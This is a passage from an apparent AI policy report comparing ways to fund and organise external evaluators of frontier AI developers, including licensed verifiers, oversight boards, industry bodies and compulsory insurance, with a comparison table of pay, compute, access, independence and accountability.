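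Compulsory insurance depends on the courts holding developers responsible. Weil and Arnold (2025) argued in their comments for California, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, that insurance was unlikely to work without liability. A company that nobody can sue has little to insure against. The liability shield in the first version of California's SB 813 would therefore have undermined compulsory insurance, while the FRONTIER Act is compatible with it because it leaves developers open to lawsuits.

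### Comparing and combining the forms

The ratings in this table are judgements. They assume that Congress passes whatever law each form needs.

| | Pay freedom | Compute | Legal power of access | Independence from companies | Accountability to the public | Time to set up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing licensed verifiers | High, if fees are large enough | Developers' queries and rented machines | Strong under the FRONTIER Act | Weak if developers choose and pay them | Indirect, through the licensing office | Over two years to a first report |
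| Fee-funded agency | Medium: up to $400,000 at the FDA | Rented machines, and free queries by law | Strong | Fairly strong | Direct | Probably one to three years |
| Contractor-run centre | High: over $600,000 without an exception | Very good at national laboratories | None of its own | Medium, because laboratories work with developers | Through its sponsor, with much kept secret | Months at an existing centre |
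| Single oversight board | High in law, but officials can cut it | Little, unless it runs tests | Strong over auditors | Strong | Through the agency that appoints it | About a year for the PCAOB |
| Industry body | Very high: about $1 million proposed | Good, from an industry levy | Strong once membership is compulsory | Weak to medium | Weak, unless the supervisor is active | Months if voluntary, years if compulsory |
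| Compulsory insurance | High | Insurers' money and developers' queries | By contract | Strong for ordinary accidents, weak for catastrophes | Weak, because most terms are private | Years, and only if insurers take part |

No form does well on every criterion. The forms with the most freedom to set pay tend to be the least accountable to the public. Some forms have a strong right of access by law, but the law could give the same right to any of the others.

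Governments can combine private evaluation with public enforcement. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes a draft in which private evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine developers. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent danger would have to tell the department within 72 hours, and the department could ask a federal judge to stop the model. Public officials could act without employing the evaluators, but they would have to persuade a judge that the evaluators were right.

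A contractor-run centre could help with recruitment. The licensing office described earlier would need about 15 experts, six of them to repeat a sample of the audits. If those six worked at a research centre on METR's midpoint salary and the other nine worked in the office at the federal ceiling, total pay for all 15 would be about $4.1 million a year. The office would still make the decisions that contractors can't, and the people running the most demanding tests would earn twice the federal maximum. NIST could start the testing through the centre it already sponsors, before Congress agrees on a licensing law.

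An oversight board fits well with competing verifiers, since the PCAOB already inspects private auditors. The board could also run a pooled fund and assign verifiers to developers, which would remove most of the verifiers' reason to be lenient. Combining the board with an industry body would be riskier, because companies might then influence both the rules and the people who judge whether auditors applied them properly. Nguyen and colleagues would keep these roles apart by having AI companies pay for testing tools that all evaluators could share, but not for the work of defining what "safe" means.

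Insurance can be added to any of these arrangements. CSIS would combine licensed verifiers, who would give insurers the information they lack, with a federal backstop for the largest losses, which would limit what insurers might have to pay. The nuclear industry has worked in roughly this way for decades. Insurers send their own engineers to inspect the plants, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission still keeps at least two inspectors at nearly every site.
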